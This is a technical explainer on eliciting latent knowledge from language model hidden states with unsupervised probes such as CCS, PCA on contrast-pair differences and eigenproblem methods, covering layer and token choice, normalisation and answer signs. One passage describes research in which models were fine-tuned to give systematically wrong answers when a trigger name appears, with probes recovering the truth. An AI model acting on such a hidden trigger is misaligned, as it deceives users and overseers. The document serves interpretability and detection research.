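Jang and colleagues found that a model's judgment of an answer is easier to read from its hidden states when the prompt asks for that judgment. The end of the prompt seems to matter too. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, asking whether a statement was correct changed the truth direction only if the prompt also ended with an "Answer" cue. Without the cue, the direction was close to the one for the bare statement. Whether the last token was a colon or a full stop made almost no difference. These comparisons measure how similar the directions are, not which is most accurate, but they are a reason to write the prompt as a complete question with a clear place for the answer.

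Burns and colleagues used between 8 and 13 prompts per dataset and usually trained on all of them together. With 1,000 questions and nine prompts, the model has to process 18,000 texts. Farquhar and colleagues compared one prompt with several and found no major effect. A single prompt was slightly worse on BoolQ for two of their three models and slightly better on film reviews for Chinchilla. One prompt is therefore enough to train a probe, but trying a few more is worthwhile because accuracy can depend on the wording. Anyone who combines several prompts should normalise the hidden states for each prompt separately, because a change of wording shifts them all.

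### Choosing a layer

A single pass through the model computes the hidden states at every layer, so keeping them all requires only extra storage. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) provides software that extracts the states, trains a probe without labels at each layer, and trains other probes with labels for comparison.

Burns and colleagues used the last layer for simplicity, but found that middle layers worked better for two of their models, T5 and UnifiedQA. Results with labelled probes are similar. *DePass* (2025) reports that accuracy rises with depth and often passes 90% in the middle-to-late layers of Llama and Qwen models. In both *Probing the Geometry of Truth* and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, the best layer for 70-billion-parameter Llama models was layer 33 of 80. Farquhar and colleagues chose layer 30 of 80 for Chinchilla, although most other layers gave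 similar results.

Middle layers have another advantage when the model's output may be untrustworthy. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes could usually still recover the correct answer, especially in the middle layers. The best of these probes used contrast pairs, but they also used labels.

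Without labels, nobody can tell which layer is most accurate, so it's better to choose one before looking at any results. A layer 40–50% of the way through the model is a reasonable default. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found the same best layer in the base and chat versions of each model family it tested, so a layer that works for one version will probably suit the other. Using the same layer in a different family is riskier. *The Truth Was Never Gone* found that the depth at which probes began to fail differed between families, so it's worth plotting results for all layers.

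### Choosing a token

In most current language models, a token's hidden state can depend only on that token and the ones before it. The last token's state is the usual choice because it is the only one that can reflect the whole text.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that researchers assume the model carries information about truth through to the end of a statement. "Boston is in the US." becomes true before the full stop, and the information may not reach that last token. The objection is weaker for a contrast pair that ends with the answer, because the last token is then the one that makes the text true or false.

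It does matter if the prompt adds a full stop after the answer. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, compared the two positions at layer 16 of Llama 2 7B. They tested CCS and PCA on differences, which takes the direction along which the differences between φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻) vary most. The accuracies in per cent, with those for CCS averaged over 30 random starts, include:

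| Dataset | CCS, answer | CCS, full stop | PCA, answer | PCA, full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100 | 91 | 100 | 56 |
| Statements about cities | 99 | 99 | 99 | 51 |
| Product reviews | 93 | 93 | 94 | 53 |
| Film reviews | 87 | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| Textual inference (SNLI) | 71 | 85 | 77 | 81 |

PCA's accuracy was close to chance on three datasets when it used the hidden states at the full stop, but those states still contained information about truth. For the statements about cities, the direction with the second-greatest variance gave 97% accuracy, because something other than truth varied more at that position. Using the hidden states at the answer itself is safer for PCA, while the evidence for CCS is mixed.

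Some researchers average the hidden states of all the tokens instead. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that this made probes trained with labels worse at detecting truthfulness but not sentiment, perhaps because the sentiment of a review is spread over the whole text. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* chose averaging after comparing it with other options, but the comparison covered only the five layers that had done best with averaging, which may have biased the result in its favour.

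Averaging has another drawback for contrast pairs. If each token's hidden state depends only on that token and earlier ones, the two texts have identical hidden states until the answer. When the answer is a single token at the end, averaging divides the difference between the texts by 100 in a 100-token text but by only 20 in a 20-token text, so short questions would count for more than long ones.

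Code that picks tokens by counting back from the end needs checking. Chat models wrap their input in markers of varying length, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* warns that the third token from the end can therefore be a different kind of token from one model family to another. Software that processes texts in batches may also pad the shorter ones with filler tokens, and it's easy to save a filler token's hidden state by mistake.

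### Encoders and decoders

Encoder-only models, such as DeBERTa, compute each token's hidden state from the whole text. Decoder-only models, such as GPT-J and the Llama models, use only the text up to and including that token. Both kinds take the question and answer together as one text.

T5 and UnifiedQA have both an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the reply. To use the decoder's hidden states, Burns and colleagues give the question to the encoder and the proposed answer to the decoder. To use the encoder's hidden states, they give the encoder both the question and the answer and leave the decoder's input empty. If the encoder received only the question, its input would be the same for both texts of a pair, so it would produce identical hidden states that no probe could tell apart.

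Burns and colleagues trained CCS on each of the two parts and chose the one that generally gave the lower loss, the quantity that CCS minimises. This requires no labels, and for UnifiedQA it led them to choose the encoder. However, *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) reports an average accuracy over five datasets of 68.6% with UnifiedQA's encoder and 83.1% with its decoder. The gap was largest on BoolQ, at 52.3% against 97.8%, though BoolQ was in UnifiedQA's training data. The probe's outputs there were more confident for the encoder. Since the loss rewards confidence, it may be a poor guide to which part is more accurate.

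The decoder, however, is closer to the output, which makes it more vulnerable to misleading prompts. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions in the prompt, the accuracy of CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5% with UnifiedQA's decoder but rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%, with its encoder. For an encoder-decoder model, it makes sense to try both parts and look closely at the questions on which they disagree.

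With a decoder-only model there is no such choice, but CCS has sometimes done poorly on these models. GPT-J, the only decoder-only model in Burns and colleagues' experiments, had the lowest average accuracy of the six models, 61.7%. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, looked into why CCS does poorly on models of this type. But Schouten and Bloem's results with Llama 2 show that CCS can work very well on simple statements.

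### Normalisation

The two texts of a pair differ in two obvious ways. One ends with "Yes" and the other with "No", and one is true and the other false. Only the second difference is of any use, but the first may well have a larger effect on the hidden states. To remove it, Burns and colleagues compute

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻,

where μ⁺ is the average of φ(x⁺) over all the questions and μ⁻ is the average of φ(x⁻). This doesn't require labels, because it depends only on which answer each text contains.

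A small example with two-dimensional hidden states shows the effect. The first coordinate is +5 if the text ends with "Yes" and −5 if it ends with "No". The second is +1 if the text is true and −1 if it is false. The correct answers to the four questions are yes, no, yes and no.

| Question | Correct answer | φ(x⁺) | φ(x⁻) | φ̃(x⁺) | φ̃(x⁻) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | (5, 1) | (−5, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
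| 2 | No | (5, −1) | (−5, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | Yes | (5, 1) | (−5, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| 4 | No | (5, −1) | (−5, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |

Here μ⁺ = (5, 0) and μ⁻ = (−5, 0). The second coordinate of each average is zero because half the "Yes" texts are true and half are false, and likewise for the "No" texts. Subtracting the averages therefore removes the first coordinate and leaves the second untouched. (If all four answers were the same, it would remove both.)

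Without this step, a probe could use the first coordinate alone to give every "Yes" text a probability near 1 and every "No" text a probability near 0. The two probabilities would add up to 1 for each question, as the rule for negation requires, but the probe would answer "Yes" to every question.

Many researchers also rescale the hidden states. Burns and colleagues divide them all by a single number based on their average length, and they consider this less important than subtracting the averages. Farquhar and colleagues, like Fry and colleagues, divide each coordinate by its own standard deviation. The choice may matter for PCA, because dividing each coordinate separately can change which direction varies most, while dividing everything by one number doesn't.

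Subtracting an average doesn't always remove every trace of the answer word from real hidden states. A discussion accompanying *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) points out that a few extreme values can distort an average. Suppose that after normalisation the first coordinate is 1, 1, 1 and −3 for four "Yes" texts and −1, −1, −1 and 3 for the matching "No" texts. Both sets average zero, but a cut-off at zero still correctly sorts six of the eight texts by answer word. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) extends normalisation to other unwanted features by applying it separately within clusters of similar pairs.

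The averages also have to suit the questions a probe will answer. When Burns and colleagues move a probe to another dataset, they compute new averages from that dataset. Someone with a single new question can't do this and has to reuse the training averages, which is reasonable only if the question is of the same type as the training questions and worded the same way.

### What the pairs contribute

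Normalisation removes what all the "Yes" texts have in common, but it does little about topic, length or style, which differ from question to question. Subtraction within each pair deals with these. Suppose the hidden states in the example had a third coordinate for topic, equal to 20 for questions about animals and −20 for questions about arithmetic. This coordinate would vary far more across the eight texts than truth does. But both texts of a pair have the same topic, so subtracting φ̃(x⁻) from φ̃(x⁺) cancels the third coordinate. This leaves only the second coordinate, which is 2 for questions 1 and 3 and −2 for questions 2 and 4.

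Fry and colleagues show that a CCS probe's answer depends only on the difference φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻). If θ is the probe's direction, the sign of θ · (φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)) determines the answer. They conclude that the pairs contribute more to CCS's success than the exact loss does, as Emmons (2023) argues in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*.

This method assumes that the two texts differ in little except the answer word and its truth, which can be hard to arrange. Schouten and Bloem examined COPA, a dataset that asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. In one item, a host served dinner to his guests, and the options are that the guests were gracious or that they went hungry. The options differ in plausibility, but one is also pleasant and the other unpleasant. In Llama 2, the direction that contrasted most strongly within pairs separated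 good events from bad ones. CCS averaged 59% accuracy on COPA when it used the answer token. The second-strongest direction predicted the correct choice 70% of the time, so the model had some of the relevant information.

Reading a few dozen pairs before training is a quick way to catch such problems. For COPA, one could ask about one option at a time, with "Yes" and "No" as the answers, so that both texts in a pair describe the same event. That would reduce the difference in tone but might not eliminate it, because agreeing that the guests went hungry is still gloomier than denying it.

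## Finding a direction that separates true from false

After normalisation, each question is a pair of vectors, φ̃(x⁺) and φ̃(x⁻). If we had labels, we would choose the direction θ that gives the smallest errors, but without them we have to optimise some other quantity, which should be at its best when θ separates true answers from false ones. CCS trains a probe to satisfy the rule for negation. Simpler methods look for the direction along which the two vectors of a pair differ most, and on average they do almost as well.

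### The CCS loss

Burns and colleagues start from the rule that the probabilities of the two texts should add up to 1. For each question they compute

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²,

which is zero when the rule holds exactly. To this they add

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²,

which is zero when the less probable of the two texts has probability 0. The CCS loss is the sum of the two terms, averaged over all the questions. For a single question it works out as follows:

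| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Either term alone can be minimized by a useless probe. Setting θ and b to zero gives every text a probability of 0.5 regardless of its hidden states, which makes the consistency term zero but the confidence term 0.25. A probe that gives every text a probability of 0 has no confidence loss, but it marks both "Yes" and "No" as false, so the consistency term is 1. With both terms, the loss reaches zero only if one text in the pair gets a probability of 1 and the other gets 0. Burns and colleagues interpret the confidence term as a second rule of logic, that every statement is either true or false.

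A probe that ignores its input and gives every text the same probability c has a loss of (2c − 1)² + c². This loss is lowest at c = 0.4, where it equals 0.20, so a training run that ends near 0.20 has done no better than such a probe.

The last row of the table shows a flaw. Reversing the signs of θ and b turns every probability p into 1 − p, so (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.8). The mirrored probe separates the two texts exactly as well and gives the opposite answer, yet its loss is 0.02 instead of 0.05. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the original loss has this downward bias for no good reason. The bias is largest at the extremes, since calling both texts true costs 2 and calling both false costs 1. Their symmetrised loss removes it. Schouten and Bloem write the new confidence term as

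min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}².

For both (0.9, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.8) the smallest of the four numbers is 0.1, so both probes now have a loss of 0.02. Because the losses are equal, we can't use them to tell which probe has "true" and "false" the right way round.

### Training the probe

No formula gives the θ and b that minimise the CCS loss, so Burns and colleagues search for them by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in whatever way lowers the loss:

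1. Append a 1 to every hidden state, so that b becomes one more weight, and start from random weights scaled to a total length of 1.
2. Minimise the loss with AdamW, a standard form of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.01 for 1,000 epochs. (An epoch is one pass through the training pairs.)
3. Repeat from ten random starts and keep the probe with the lowest loss.

None of this needs labels, and it is fast because there are only d + 1 weights to train.

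CCS also doesn't need many pairs. Burns and colleagues trained it on 1 pair, 2 pairs, 4 pairs and so on up to the full set, drawing each small sample 32 times. More pairs helped, but CCS often did well with only a few, and on some datasets one pair was enough. Results from so few pairs varied a lot, though. Training on all ten datasets together raised average accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, which is within the noise.

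The repeated starts matter because the search can end in quite different places. Fry and colleagues compared CCS probes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The average similarity was 0.78, and for GPT-Neo, a small decoder-only model, it was 0.53. On SNLI, a set of textual inference questions, 30 of Schouten and Bloem's probes that differed only in their random start ranged from 49% to 90% in accuracy. Keeping the probe with the lowest loss helps only to the extent that low loss goes with high accuracy, which it evidently didn't for UnifiedQA's encoder on BoolQ.

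### Why the confidence term matters

The confidence term was originally meant to rule out a solution that assigns everything a probability of 0.5. Schouten and Bloem tested whether it does anything more, using five datasets on which CCS averages between 87% and 100% accuracy. Accuracy stayed between 81% and 100% when they removed the consistency term, but fell to between 60% and 70% when they removed the confidence term instead. They then blocked the 0.5 solution without the confidence term, by holding θ at length 1 and discarding directions along which the training data do not vary. Accuracy was still only 58–77%.

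Their explanation starts with directions along which the hidden states vary only slightly. Suppose the two texts of a pair have projections of 0.01 and 0.02 onto θ. With b = 0, their probabilities are 0.5025 and 0.505, which add up to close to 1, so the consistency loss is tiny. But both projections are on the same side of zero, so the probe has not contrasted the texts. The confidence term steers the search away from such directions because, when θ has a fixed length, the probabilities can approach 0 or 1 only if the hidden states' projections onto θ are far from zero.

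Schouten and Bloem confirmed this on the film reviews. Probes trained with only the confidence term had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the direction in which the hidden states vary most, while probes trained with only the consistency term had almost no component along the leading directions of variance.

The probes may have done well without the consistency term partly because they had no bias term b. Normalised hidden states average zero along every direction, so a probe without b cannot give every text a probability near 0. Still, the experiment suggests that much of what CCS does is find a direction of high variance. If so, a method that looks for variance directly should do about as well.

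### PCA on differences

Burns and colleagues apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences uᵢ = φ̃(xᵢ⁺) − φ̃(xᵢ⁻), one for each question. It picks the θ of length 1 that maximises

(1/n) Σᵢ (θ · uᵢ)²,

and then sorts the questions by whether θ · uᵢ is above or below zero. They liken this to earlier work on word vectors by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who in 2016 looked for a gender direction in differences such as "she" minus "he".

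In the four-question example, where the second coordinate records truth, the differences are (0, 2) for questions 1 and 3 and (0, −2) for questions 2 and 4. The average square of the differences is 0 along the first coordinate, 4 along the second, and a value in between along any slanted direction. PCA therefore returns either (0, 1) or (0, −1). Both directions put questions 1 and 3 in one group and questions 2 and 4 in the other, but with opposite signs.

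Standard PCA software first subtracts the average difference, μ⁺ − μ⁻, which removes the effect of the answer word even if the user forgot to normalise. Without this step, PCA would find the direction of the answer word instead of the one that separates true from false, because the raw differences are (10, 2) and (10, −2), and their average square is 100 along the first coordinate but only 4 along the second.

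PCA on differences is still common. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) lists it as one of two prominent ways to get a direction from contrasting pairs. The other takes the difference between the average hidden states of the positive and negative examples, so it requires labels. The paper also uses labels with PCA, but only to set the direction's sign, by a majority vote of labelled examples at each layer.

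PCA looks like a different idea from CCS because its formula contains no logical rule. Emmons shows that the rule is there all the same, using a decomposition he credits to Nora Belrose. Write s⁺ and s⁻ for the projections of φ̃(x⁺) and φ̃(x⁻) onto θ. The quantity that PCA maximises is then

mean of (s⁺ − s⁻)² = mean of [(s⁺)² + (s⁻)²] − 2 × mean of s⁺s⁻.

The first part is large when the projections lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The second part is largest when s⁺ and s⁻ have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. PCA thus favors the same two properties as CCS, without a sigmoid or random starts.

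The direction of greatest variance is not always the one that separates true from false, and someone without labels would not know which component to use. In Schouten and Bloem's experiments with Llama 2 7B, the first principal component for RTE, another textual inference dataset, gave 49% accuracy at the answer token, and the second gave 68%. For number comparisons, at the full stop after the answer, the fourth component reached 94% and the first three scored lower.

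### Looking for two groups

Burns and colleagues see another weakness in PCA, which is that variance depends on scale. A network could store a feature in numbers ten times as large and shrink them again in the next layer without changing its behaviour, but PCA would then be much more likely to pick that feature. Their alternative, bimodal salience search, looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight groups, whatever the scale. It minimises

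L(θ) = [var{θ · uᵢ below 0} + var{θ · uᵢ at or above 0}] / var{all θ · uᵢ},

where var is the variance of the scores in each group.

Suppose four questions score −2, −2, 2 and 2 along one direction and −3, −1, 1 and 3 along another. PCA would choose the second direction because its scores have the higher variance, 5 against 4. In the two-peaked search, the second direction has a loss of (1 + 1)/5 = 0.4, while the first has a loss of 0 because its scores form two tight groups. Doubling all the scores would not change either loss.

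This search again needs gradient descent. Burns and colleagues run it from 20 random starting points for 20 epochs each, with a learning rate of 0.1. They rescale θ to length 1 after every step and keep the direction with the lowest loss.

Another way to look for two groups is k-means, a standard clustering method. It starts with two guessed centres, assigns each point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. The boundary between the groups is flat and lies halfway between the centres, so k-means also defines a direction, the line from one centre to the other. But spread in every coordinate affects the result, so a large nuisance feature can determine this direction, just as it can determine the top principal component. Farquhar and colleagues found that k-means and PCA performed similarly in all their experiments.

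### Displacements and midpoints

Fry and colleagues wanted to know what CCS is optimising in geometric terms. Besides the displacement between the two hidden states of a pair, they looked at the midpoint. Projections of 1 and −1, with a midpoint of 0, give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Projections of 5 and 3 are just as far apart, but their midpoint is 4 and the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.95, because the sigmoid is almost flat there. CCS should therefore favour directions with large displacements and midpoints close to zero. Their midpoint-displacement loss makes the trade-off explicit:

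L(θ) = (λ − 1) × mean of (s⁺ − s⁻)² + λ × mean of (s⁺ + s⁻)²,

with θ at length 1 and λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only displacements count and the method is the same as PCA on differences. As λ approaches 1, small midpoints count for more and more.

They first chose λ to imitate CCS as closely as possible. The best values all lay between 0.90 and 0.99, and the resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with those of CCS, compared with 0.17 for PCA. Two random directions in a 1,024-dimensional space have about a 1 in 10²³⁷ chance of being that similar. CCS therefore puts most of its weight on small midpoints. The remaining weight still matters because without it, at λ = 1, the loss would be lowest along directions where nothing varies, as in Schouten and Bloem's probes without the confidence term.

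Fry and colleagues then chose λ for accuracy instead. These are the average accuracies in per cent over five datasets:

| Method | UnifiedQA encoder | UnifiedQA decoder | DeBERTa | GPT-Neo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 68.6 | 83.1 | 77.4 | 55.1 | 71.1 |
| Midpoint-displacement, λ chosen to imitate CCS | 69.0 | 82.0 | 78.6 | 57.6 | 71.8 |
| Midpoint-displacement, λ chosen for accuracy | 74.1 | 81.8 | 87.4 | 59.0 | 75.6 |
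| PCA on differences | 73.8 | 75.3 | 86.1 | 57.4 | 73.1 |
| Random directions | 63.6 | 62.9 | 72.9 | 56.0 | 63.9 |

Getting the gain over CCS requires labels, because Fry and colleagues chose the λ that gave the highest accuracy on labelled training questions. The best value was often close to 0, where the method is nearly PCA, and otherwise usually large, so no value in between is an obvious default. They suggest that a few labelled examples might be enough to choose λ.

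### The eigenproblem

In a November 2025 paper, Schouten and Bloem argue that the sum of the two texts' projections should be small relative to the projections themselves. They call this relative contrast consistency. It excludes directions along which the sums are small only because the projections don't vary. Unlike the confidence term, it does not favour large variance for its own sake.

The example below shows how this differs from PCA. The two texts always have opposite projections along the truth direction, while their projections along the noise direction are larger but unrelated.

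| | Truth direction | Noise direction |
|---|---|---|
| (s⁺, s⁻) for four pairs | (2, −2), (−2, 2), (2, −2), (−2, 2) | (3, 3), (3, −3), (−3, 3), (−3, −3) |
| Mean of (s⁺)² + (s⁻)² | 8 | 18 |
| −2 × mean of s⁺s⁻ | 8 | 0 |
| Sum, which PCA maximises | 16 | 18 |
| Mean of (s⁺ + s⁻)² divided by mean of (s⁺)² + (s⁻)² | 0 | 1 |

PCA selects the noise direction because its sum is 18, compared with 16 for the truth direction. Schouten and Bloem propose two alternatives. Difference-relative contrast (DRC) drops the part of the sum that measures size and maximises the rest, −2 × mean of s⁺s⁻, which is 8 for truth and 0 for noise. Ratio-relative contrast (RRC) minimises the ratio in the last row, which is 0 if the projections always cancel, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are identical.

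Both have exact solutions. For DRC, let X⁺ be the matrix whose rows are the vectors φ̃(xᵢ⁺), let X⁻ be the same for φ̃(xᵢ⁻), and form

M = (X⁺)ᵀX⁻ + (X⁻)ᵀX⁺.

For any θ of length 1, θᵀMθ equals twice the sum of s⁺s⁻ over all the pairs. An eigenvector of M is a direction that M only stretches or flips, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which M multiplies it. The eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue is the DRC direction, and standard software computes it in one step. In the four-question example, the only non-zero entry of M is −8, in the position for the truth coordinate, so the direction is again (0, 1). RRC leads to a similar calculation that also involves the total variance of the hidden states.

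Schouten and Bloem compared both with CCS and PCA on nine datasets, again with Llama 2 7B. The results that separate the methods include these accuracies in per cent:

| Dataset and token | CCS, worst of 30 starts | CCS, median | CCS, best | PCA | DRC | RRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons, full stop | 92 | 92 | 92 | 56 | 93 | 94 |
| Product reviews, full stop | 92 | 93 | 93 | 53 | 93 | 93 |
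| Entailment Bank, full stop | 48 | 93 | 94 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| SNLI, answer | 49 | 86 | 90 | 77 | 82 | 73 |
| COPA, answer | 51 | 55 | 68 | 54 | 53 | 52 |
| RTE, answer | 46 | 50 | 61 | 49 | 50 | 50 |

DRC and RRC came within about two points of CCS's accuracy where CCS did about equally well from every starting point, even at the full stops where PCA failed. Where CCS's accuracy depended on the starting point, theirs fell between its worst and best runs. They are therefore more predictable than CCS but not more accurate, and on SNLI the median CCS probe beat both. These results come from one layer of one model, so DRC and RRC are less well tested than PCA.

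DRC is probably safer than RRC when data are scarce. RRC ignores the size of the projections, so a direction with tiny but perfectly opposed projections scores as well as the truth direction. With fewer pairs than dimensions (600 pairs, say, in a space of 4,096), many directions will make every training sum exactly zero, and the ratio is no help in distinguishing them.

Unlike CCS, the eigenvalues also indicate whether the pairs differ in more than one respect. If they differ in only one, one eigenvalue should stand out from the rest, as it did for the product reviews. COPA, whose pairs differ in pleasantness as well as plausibility, had two that stood out, and SNLI had a gradual decline. The datasets where no single eigenvalue stood out were the ones on which CCS was unreliable. This check needs no labels, but a single large eigenvalue could also come from a consistent difference other than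 truth.

One can also use the further eigenvectors to find other distinctions between statements. Schouten and Bloem applied DRC to statements that place a city in the right or wrong country, with and without "not", giving four versions per city. The first direction separated true statements from false ones. The second separated them by whether the country was right, regardless of "not", and the third by whether the statement contained "not".

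When nobody knows which of several directions represents truth, another option is to combine them. Canavan and colleagues tried this with the first 128 or 256 PCA components and with the same numbers of random probes. They added the probes one at a time, reversing the sign of any probe that disagreed with the current combination on most of the training questions, so that they would not cancel each other out. The combinations helped with some competing features, but not reliably.

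### How much does the loss matter?

Burns and colleagues compared three of these methods in 2022 on their ten datasets. The average accuracies in per cent were:

| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| PCA on differences | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 70.1 |
| Two-peaked search | 63.6 | 77.9 | 61.9 | 67.4 | 80.0 | 70.2 |

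The averages exclude a sixth model, T0, because its training included nine of the ten datasets. CCS has the highest average, but only by about one percentage point, and each of the other methods beats it on at least one model. Burns and colleagues estimate that the standard error of such averages is at most about 0.8 points, so the lead is weak evidence that CCS is better. CCS was also slightly less sensitive to prompt wording. The standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts was 3.2 points, compared with 4.1 for PCA and 3.7 for the two-peaked search.

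Emmons concludes from this comparison that the contrast pairs account for almost all of the performance. By his count, the simpler methods reach 97–98% of CCS's accuracy, although neither uses its loss. Subtracting one hidden state from the other within each pair often leaves truth as the most prominent feature, so most reasonable methods will find it. He adds that other researchers had usually attributed CCS's success to its logical rule and hardly mentioned the pairs.

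Later results mostly support him. Fry and colleagues found that several different losses did about as well as CCS. Their random directions are even stronger evidence, since they averaged 63.9% without training. With DeBERTa, they reached about 81% on both film and product reviews. As with the other methods, each direction is scored by the better of its two readings. A random direction can do this well only if truth accounts for a large share of the differences between the two texts. Farquhar and colleagues report that PCA and k-means performed well at the layer they used in Chinchilla and varied less between runs than CCS.

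The term b probably doesn't explain CCS's small lead over PCA and the two-peaked search. Emmons suggested it might, because those two methods have no such term and use zero as the cutoff. But Fry and colleagues showed algebraically that b cancels out of the final answer, so it could help only by changing which θ the training finds.

His argument holds for averages, but individual cases vary widely. On T0, PCA reached 65.3% and CCS 77.6%. With UnifiedQA's decoder on the product reviews, Fry and colleagues got 76.8% from PCA and 94.0% from CCS. PCA did better with DeBERTa on AG News, a set of news articles to sort by topic, where it got 82.5% and CCS got exactly 50%. Schouten and Bloem's probes without the confidence term show that even good pairs do not make up for a bad objective. The pairs make truth easy to find in many datasets. The choice of method matters most in the others, where someone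 without labels cannot tell which method has failed.

### Which method to try first

PCA on differences is the best starting point, as Emmons also recommends. It takes one short calculation, has no learning rate or random starts to set, and scores within about a point of CCS in one of the two published averages and above it in the other. It should use the hidden state at the answer token. The first five or so components are worth saving, because the direction that separates true from false is sometimes not the top one.

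DRC is a good second step because it uses the same hidden states and needs only a few more lines of code. If it gives the same answers as PCA, CCS will probably add little. If DRC and PCA disagree on many questions, PCA's top component may well be a direction along which the data vary a lot without distinguishing the two texts. In that case, DRC's direction is probably the better choice.

CCS takes the most care to run. It is useful for reproducing published results, or as a further comparison when PCA and DRC disagree. It should be run with the symmetrised loss and at least ten starts, keeping all the probes instead of only the best one. If the probes give very different answers, the pairs probably differ in more than one respect, and rewriting the questions is likely to help more than further training.

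None of these methods protects against a feature that is stronger than truth and also takes opposite values in the two texts of a pair. Canavan and colleagues tested PCA and CCS on data with such features, on uneven mixtures of true and false, and on questions without a factual answer, and neither method was reliable on all three. Working on the pairs will therefore usually improve results more than working on the loss.

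## Turning probe scores into yes, no or no answer

A trained CCS probe gives two probabilities for each question, p(x⁺) for the text that ends in "Yes" and p(x⁻) for the text that ends in "No". A short formula combines them into one number. Converting that number into an answer requires one more bit of information, which the probe can't supply. For some questions, it is best to give no answer.

### The inference rule

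If the probe obeyed the rule for negation exactly, p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) would be the same number, the probability that the answer is "Yes". Training only pushes them towards agreement, so Burns and colleagues take the average,

p̃(q) = ½[p(x⁺) + 1 − p(x⁻)],

and answer "Yes" if it is above 0.5. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 this gives ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

The average is above 0.5 exactly when p(x⁺) is larger than p(x⁻), so the rule picks the text with the higher probability. But the average can hide contradictions between the two probabilities. The pairs (0.9, 0.8) and (0.55, 0.45) both give 0.55, even though in the first pair the probe rates both "Yes" and "No" as very likely true. The two probabilities are therefore worth saving along with the average.

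PCA and DRC produce a score, θ · (φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)), rather than a probability, and the cut-off is zero. In 2023, a team at the research group EleutherAI working on a successor to CCS found that taking this difference was often necessary for good performance. Scoring only the "Yes" text would halve the computation, but the saving is not worth the likely loss in performance. The team also averaged the scores over several paraphrases of each question.

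### Which group is the true one?

Reversing the signs of θ and b turns a score of 0.85 into 0.15 and every "Yes" into a "No". The symmetrised CCS loss, PCA and DRC provide no basis for choosing between the two versions. This sign ambiguity means that the methods sort the questions into two groups without showing which group has the answer "Yes".

Most researchers decide whether a high probe score means yes or no by checking both readings against the test labels and reporting the better one. Burns and colleagues did this in 2022, as did Wen and colleagues in 2025 for their CCS comparison. Canavan and colleagues did much the same in 2026, choosing the reading with the higher AUROC.

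Scoring only the better of the two readings raises the expected accuracy of even random guesses above 50%. Burns and colleagues' usual test set has 400 questions. Random guesses get 200 right on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If a set of guesses gets only 190 right, the opposite reading gets 210, so the better reading scores 200 plus the guesses' distance from 200. That distance averages 10 × √(2/π), or about 8, so the expected accuracy is 208/400 = 52%. On a test set of 50 questions, it would be almost 56%.

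For a probe that scores 80%, the labels account for far more than two points of accuracy, which would matter little. If a coin flip decided which scores mean yes and which mean no, every method, including CCS, would average 50%.

Burns and colleagues describe choosing separately for each test set whether a high score means "true" or "false". This creates another problem, because the same probe could look accurate on both film reviews and news topics even if a high score meant "true" for the reviews and "false" for the news.

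### A few known answers

Anyone who knows the answers to a handful of the questions can use them to choose the reading that gets more of them right. The chance of choosing correctly, in per cent, depends on how accurate the probe is under its correct reading:

| Known answers | Probe is 60% accurate | 70% accurate | 85% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 70 | 85 |
| 5 | 68 | 84 | 97 |
| 11 | 75 | 92 | 99.7 |
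| 25 | 85 | 98 | over 99.9 |

Eleven questions with known answers are plenty to settle the sign of a good probe. A weak probe needs many more, though if it is only 60% accurate, its low accuracy is a bigger problem than its unknown sign. The known answers should include both "Yes" and "No", since a probe with a misplaced cut-off may put nearly everything in one group.

The figures depend on the known questions being similar to the others. If people know only the easy answers, they have to assume that the direction means the same thing on hard questions. Easy-to-hard training relies on a stronger form of this assumption, because it uses the easy answers to choose among all possible directions, whereas here they only determine which end of the direction means yes. EleutherAI's team also used labelled examples to settle this sign.

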